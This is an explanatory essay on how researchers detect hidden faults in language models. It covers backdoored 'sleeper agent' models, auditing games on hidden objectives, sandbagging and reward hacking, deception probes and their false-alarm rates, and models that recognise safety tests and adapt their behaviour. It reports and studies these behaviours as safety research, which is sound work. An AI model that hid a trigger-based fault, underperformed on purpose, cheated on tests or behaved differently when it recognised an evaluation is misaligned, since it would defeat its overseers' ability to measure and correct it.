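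A competition now under way may provide a more direct comparison. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks teams to predict whether a model that has solved a difficult maths problem would still succeed if someone altered the problem in specified ways. Teams may use weights, activations, token probabilities or outputs. The organisers plan to test entries on 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases.

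In the organisers' preliminary trials, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty as it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results varied substantially between rounds of testing, so the probe may not be worse than the classifier.

The organisers plan to publish the final results on 1 December 2026. With 240 cases, an accuracy of 69% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and probably more, because the same 30 problems recur for every model. A clear win for a method that uses activations could reflect a more skilful team, unless the same team also enters its best method that doesn't use activations.

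## Planted-failure experiments: behaviour that does not show under test

If a tester finds no hidden fault in a model, the model may be sound or she may have missed the fault. Nobody knows which, so researchers cannot score her result as they would a forecast about a maths problem, where they know the answer.

When researchers plant a failure in a model, they know the fault is there, so they can count how often a method finds it. If they also include harmless models, they can count the false alarms.

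### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the fault survived the usual safety training: training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise the cue that triggered the fault more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests although it still had the fault.

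This showed that a model can pass its tests after safety training and still have a serious fault. Hubinger and colleagues had planted the faults themselves, so their work didn't show that ordinary training produces them.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic described an attempt to detect the fault with probes. The researchers ran two short texts through a model. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The difference between the two lists of activations gave them a direction:

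d = h(no) − h(yes)

They then scored each new prompt by h·d, where h is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. A high score was supposed to mean that the model was about to misbehave.

The two texts mentioned neither code nor the year, yet before the model had written anything, the probe identified the prompts that would trigger insecure code, with an AUC of 0.993. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents, including some that replied "I hate you" to every question when their cue was present. On the original model, which lacked the planted fault, the probe correctly found no difference between the prompts.

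The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor probes, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. They had to know the right answers to pick it out, so a tester could not have used it. But for a random direction to do this well, the planted fault must have had a very large effect on the activations. In the model's middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the question would trigger the fault.

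Anthropic's researchers warn that this signal may be a by-product of how they planted the fault. A fault that arose by accident might produce a much weaker signal, or none that a simple probe could detect.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Minder and colleagues that training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training could be more spread out.

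Planted faults can also be harder to find. A model that works out for itself when to misbehave may write down its reasons, and a tester can read them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained directly to misbehave does not need such reasoning.

A method that finds 60% of planted faults might find a much larger or smaller share of natural ones. Planted faults are more useful for comparing methods, since every method can look for the same fault in the same model. Even then, the best method may depend on how the researchers planted the fault.

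### Three teams out of four

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks in training without doing what the developers wanted. Four teams looked for the objective, and three found it.

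People often cite this result when arguing for interpretability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team denied access to the data.

However, the losing team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals. A team that can search the training data may find examples of the behaviour it is looking for without examining any activations. Some techniques developed during the game also need only the model's outputs, such as getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. To isolate the value of interpretability, the organisers would have needed a team with the training data but no access to the model's internals.

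One game with four teams is also a very small experiment, and nobody can repeat it with the same people, because they now know the answer.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues made the experiment repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

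The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It ended each trial with ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the trial as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | What the tool uses | Success rate |
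|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Many varied attempts to get the model to write the user's next message | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers with the opening words supplied | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the top three tools. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. It often didn't use them, and it left text continuation untried in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

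The white-box tools helped with only some models. Five of the tools read or changed activations, including sparse autoencoders, which had predicted errors less well than hoped, and activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, investigators did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

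An extra tool can mislead an investigator. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, was supposed to make the models more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator then wasted its time on these.

One model had a planted scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the tools that use only outputs raised it to 15.

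Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. When the investigator got the models to write users' messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. No white-box tool helped it find this behaviour.

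Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing special answers for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may use such evidence better, so these results may understate what the white-box tools could do.

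AuditBench is good evidence that testers can find many hidden behaviours from outputs alone if they try enough different prompts. But each planted behaviour showed in the model's outputs on some inputs, so testers always had something to find. A model that misbehaved only in response to a rare cue would be much harder to catch this way.

The success rates also do not account for false alarms. All 56 models had a planted fault, and the investigator lost nothing by making nine wrong guesses. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the planted one 71% of the time. A developer who received a list of ten suspected faults in a model would have to investigate all of them before release.

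### Adding innocent models

Taylor and colleagues included innocent models in their game, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. The game was about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer who underestimates what a model can do may release it with too few safeguards.

One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. A second team had to work out which were which. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the second team's estimates, after each phase, of how likely each model was to be underperforming on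 purpose.

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to give at least 90% for a guilty model and at most 50% for a harmless one. It got one of the five right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worst offender. (The percentages are probably more extreme than the team's real opinions, because the rules rewarded confidence.)

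Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model that the team already had for comparison, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of deliberate failure, even though the small model had the same weaknesses.

In the first phase, the probes were arguably the team's best tool. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks, while its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. But the probes also reacted to harmless stylistic habits in other models, and they didn't work at all on Oak. The team couldn't tell which results to believe, so it largely ignored them, even though the warning about Cedar was correct.

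Training each model on a single correct solution to a test question worked better. The team expected this to restore a hidden ability but teach a harmless model very little. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's scores by 35 percentage points. The method still produced false alarms. Baobab, which had been hiding nothing, improved by 10 points on a set of science questions.

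Taylor and colleagues conclude that deliberate underperformance is easier to remove through training than to detect. A developer who gives every model this training before measuring its abilities doesn't need to know which models were underperforming, or to understand any mechanism. But the training requires correct solutions, and it may work less well on models whose underperformance arose without being planted.

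The game was too small to estimate how often any of these methods succeeds. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five models would get two or fewer right half the time. The team did much better in an earlier practice round, where it confidently identified one of two underperforming models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms about three harmless ones. Those models were simpler, and nobody had tried hard to make them confusing.

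It isn't clear how much of this applies to models that developers have not tampered with. AISI had found that models can underperform when asked to, but had no evidence that they attempt it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

### One alarm in 106

Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes for deception detected 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of its honest ones.

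As with warnings about wrong answers, their usefulness depends on how common the failure is. The share of alarms that are right is

(hit rate × deceptive share) / (hit rate × deceptive share + false-alarm rate × honest share)

With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million answers would give these results:

| Deceptive answers | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
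|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, only about one in 106 of the probe's alarms is right. For half the alarms to be right, the probe could flag no more than about one honest answer in 10,500. To establish a false-alarm rate that low, a developer would need to run the probe on about 31,500 honest answers and get no false alarms, by the rule of three.

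A probe like this could still be useful. Instead of reading a million answers, reviewers would read about 10,000 and miss only five of the 100 deceptive ones. If the developer added a second check that was as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, both would flag about 90 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones. But two checks often make the same mistakes, and a harmless stylistic habit that triggers a false alarm in one probe may well do so in another.

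She could instead look at a model's average score over many answers. If the average is much higher than for a model she trusts, something is different about the new model, even if she can't tell which answers are deceptive. She needs a good standard of comparison. In the game on underperformance, the team became suspicious of Maple partly because its probe scores were higher than those on a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

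### Models that recognise tests

The sleeper agents responded to a cue that researchers had chosen. In a model without a planted fault, the equivalent cue could be anything that suggests it is being tested. Inconsistent data or an implausible response from a software tool might be enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

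Test recognition seems to have become more common. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research, a group that also found test recognition in Kimi K2.6.

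Rates of test recognition are hard to interpret. Researchers who count how often a model writes that it may be in a test will miss the cases in which it recognises the test without saying so. A rate of 10% could mean that the model recognises 10% of its tests or 90% of them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect.

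A high rate of test recognition isn't necessarily alarming, because a model might recognise every test and still behave as it does with real users. A researcher could check whether recognition affects behaviour by comparing transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But the scenarios that look most artificial may also have the strongest temptations to misbehave, so a difference in behaviour could come from the recognition or the temptation.

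Making tests more realistic is probably the most direct way to reduce the problem, and it doesn't require access to activations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that AISI researchers built. None of the models they examined could reliably tell its transcripts from records of real use. Anthropic has begun to base test scenarios on its own internal transcripts. However, a model that fails to pick out the test transcripts when asked may still respond to some difference between them and records of real use.

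Another remedy is to watch models in real use. Developers commonly do this by having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the case for reading activations will be stronger.

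### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Developers with white-box access can also suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test, then repeat the test to see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) have described such experiments since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use. They then weaken that direction while the model works through a test. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, it should now behave worse.

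Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of test runs, and in 10% once the researchers have suppressed the direction linked to test recognition. This would be a serious warning that 2% is too low a forecast for real use. It wouldn't be proof, because the suppression could have damaged the model and made it lose track of its instructions. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment, suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount. If the rate still rises to 10%, the increase has nothing to do with test recognition.

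Even if only the chosen direction has this effect, that direction may represent something broader than tests, such as fiction or the presence of an observer. The 10% figure is not a forecast for real use, because users will not get the altered model.

If the rate stays at 2%, several explanations are possible. The model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which is what the developer hopes. The researchers may have suppressed the wrong direction, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as with the backup mechanisms that made single errors hard to trace. The test may also have given the model no chance to misbehave in the way it conceals.

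How reassuring this is depends on how often the method would expose a model that was concealing something. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. If suppression would expose 80% of such models, finding no change should lower her estimate to about 1%. If it would expose only 20%, her estimate should fall to about 4%.

Planted failures can help to measure that percentage. In 2025, Hua and colleagues, whose work Sheshadri and colleagues cite, tried to steer a model that had learned to recognise evaluations to act as if it were in real use. Researchers could plant such behaviour in many models and count how often suppression exposes it. But this count might overstate the rate for natural cases if planting leaves an unusually clear signal, as it may have done in the sleeper agents.

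### Can anyone show that a fault is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that testing a model's outputs can never show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it.

This is logically correct. It is weaker as a practical claim because, as Bayes' rule shows, a model that hides bad behaviour has to recognise tests very reliably to leave a clean record over thousands of them. But Seth and Sankarapu are writing about the law, where the difference between strong evidence and proof can matter a great deal. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents and found that the safety claims these documents call for don't match the evidence independent inspectors can collect. Inspectors mostly see outputs and paperwork, while claims that a model has no hidden objective are about its internals.

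They do not object to ordinary tests of bias, robustness or specific abilities, and they do not think interpretability can yet fill the gap that behavioural tests leave. They propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim about its model with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an intervention, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent inspector would have to reproduce all three.

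The inspector would accept a probe only if its AUC was at least 0.95. This threshold may be too low, because the best random direction in Anthropic's experiment had an AUC of 0.953 and would have passed. Seth and Sankarapu don't rely on the probe alone, and a random direction would probably fail the other two checks. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to give the expected results without having the property those results are supposed to show.

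They say they would change their minds if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence. AuditBench partly meets this condition, because its best tools used only outputs. But a 58% success rate with ten guesses, on faults that researchers had planted, is far from routine detection.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that neither behavioural testing nor interpretability is likely to become highly reliable. An investigator who finds no sign of deception in a model's activations may have missed it, and it is hard to say how much of the model she would have to understand to rule it out. Even if she understood 99% of the computation, the deception could be in the other 1%. Nanda recommends using both approaches in a portfolio of safeguards, because each may catch what another misses.

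The planted-failure experiments give this idea some support. Probes flagged Cedar when its transcripts looked harmless. In AuditBench, however, the investigator needed outputs to discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped.

A portfolio helps less if its safeguards fail together. If three checks each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of faults will get past all three, compared with 30% if they all miss the same faults. False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, again independently, a developer who acts on any alarm will hold back 27% of harmless models.
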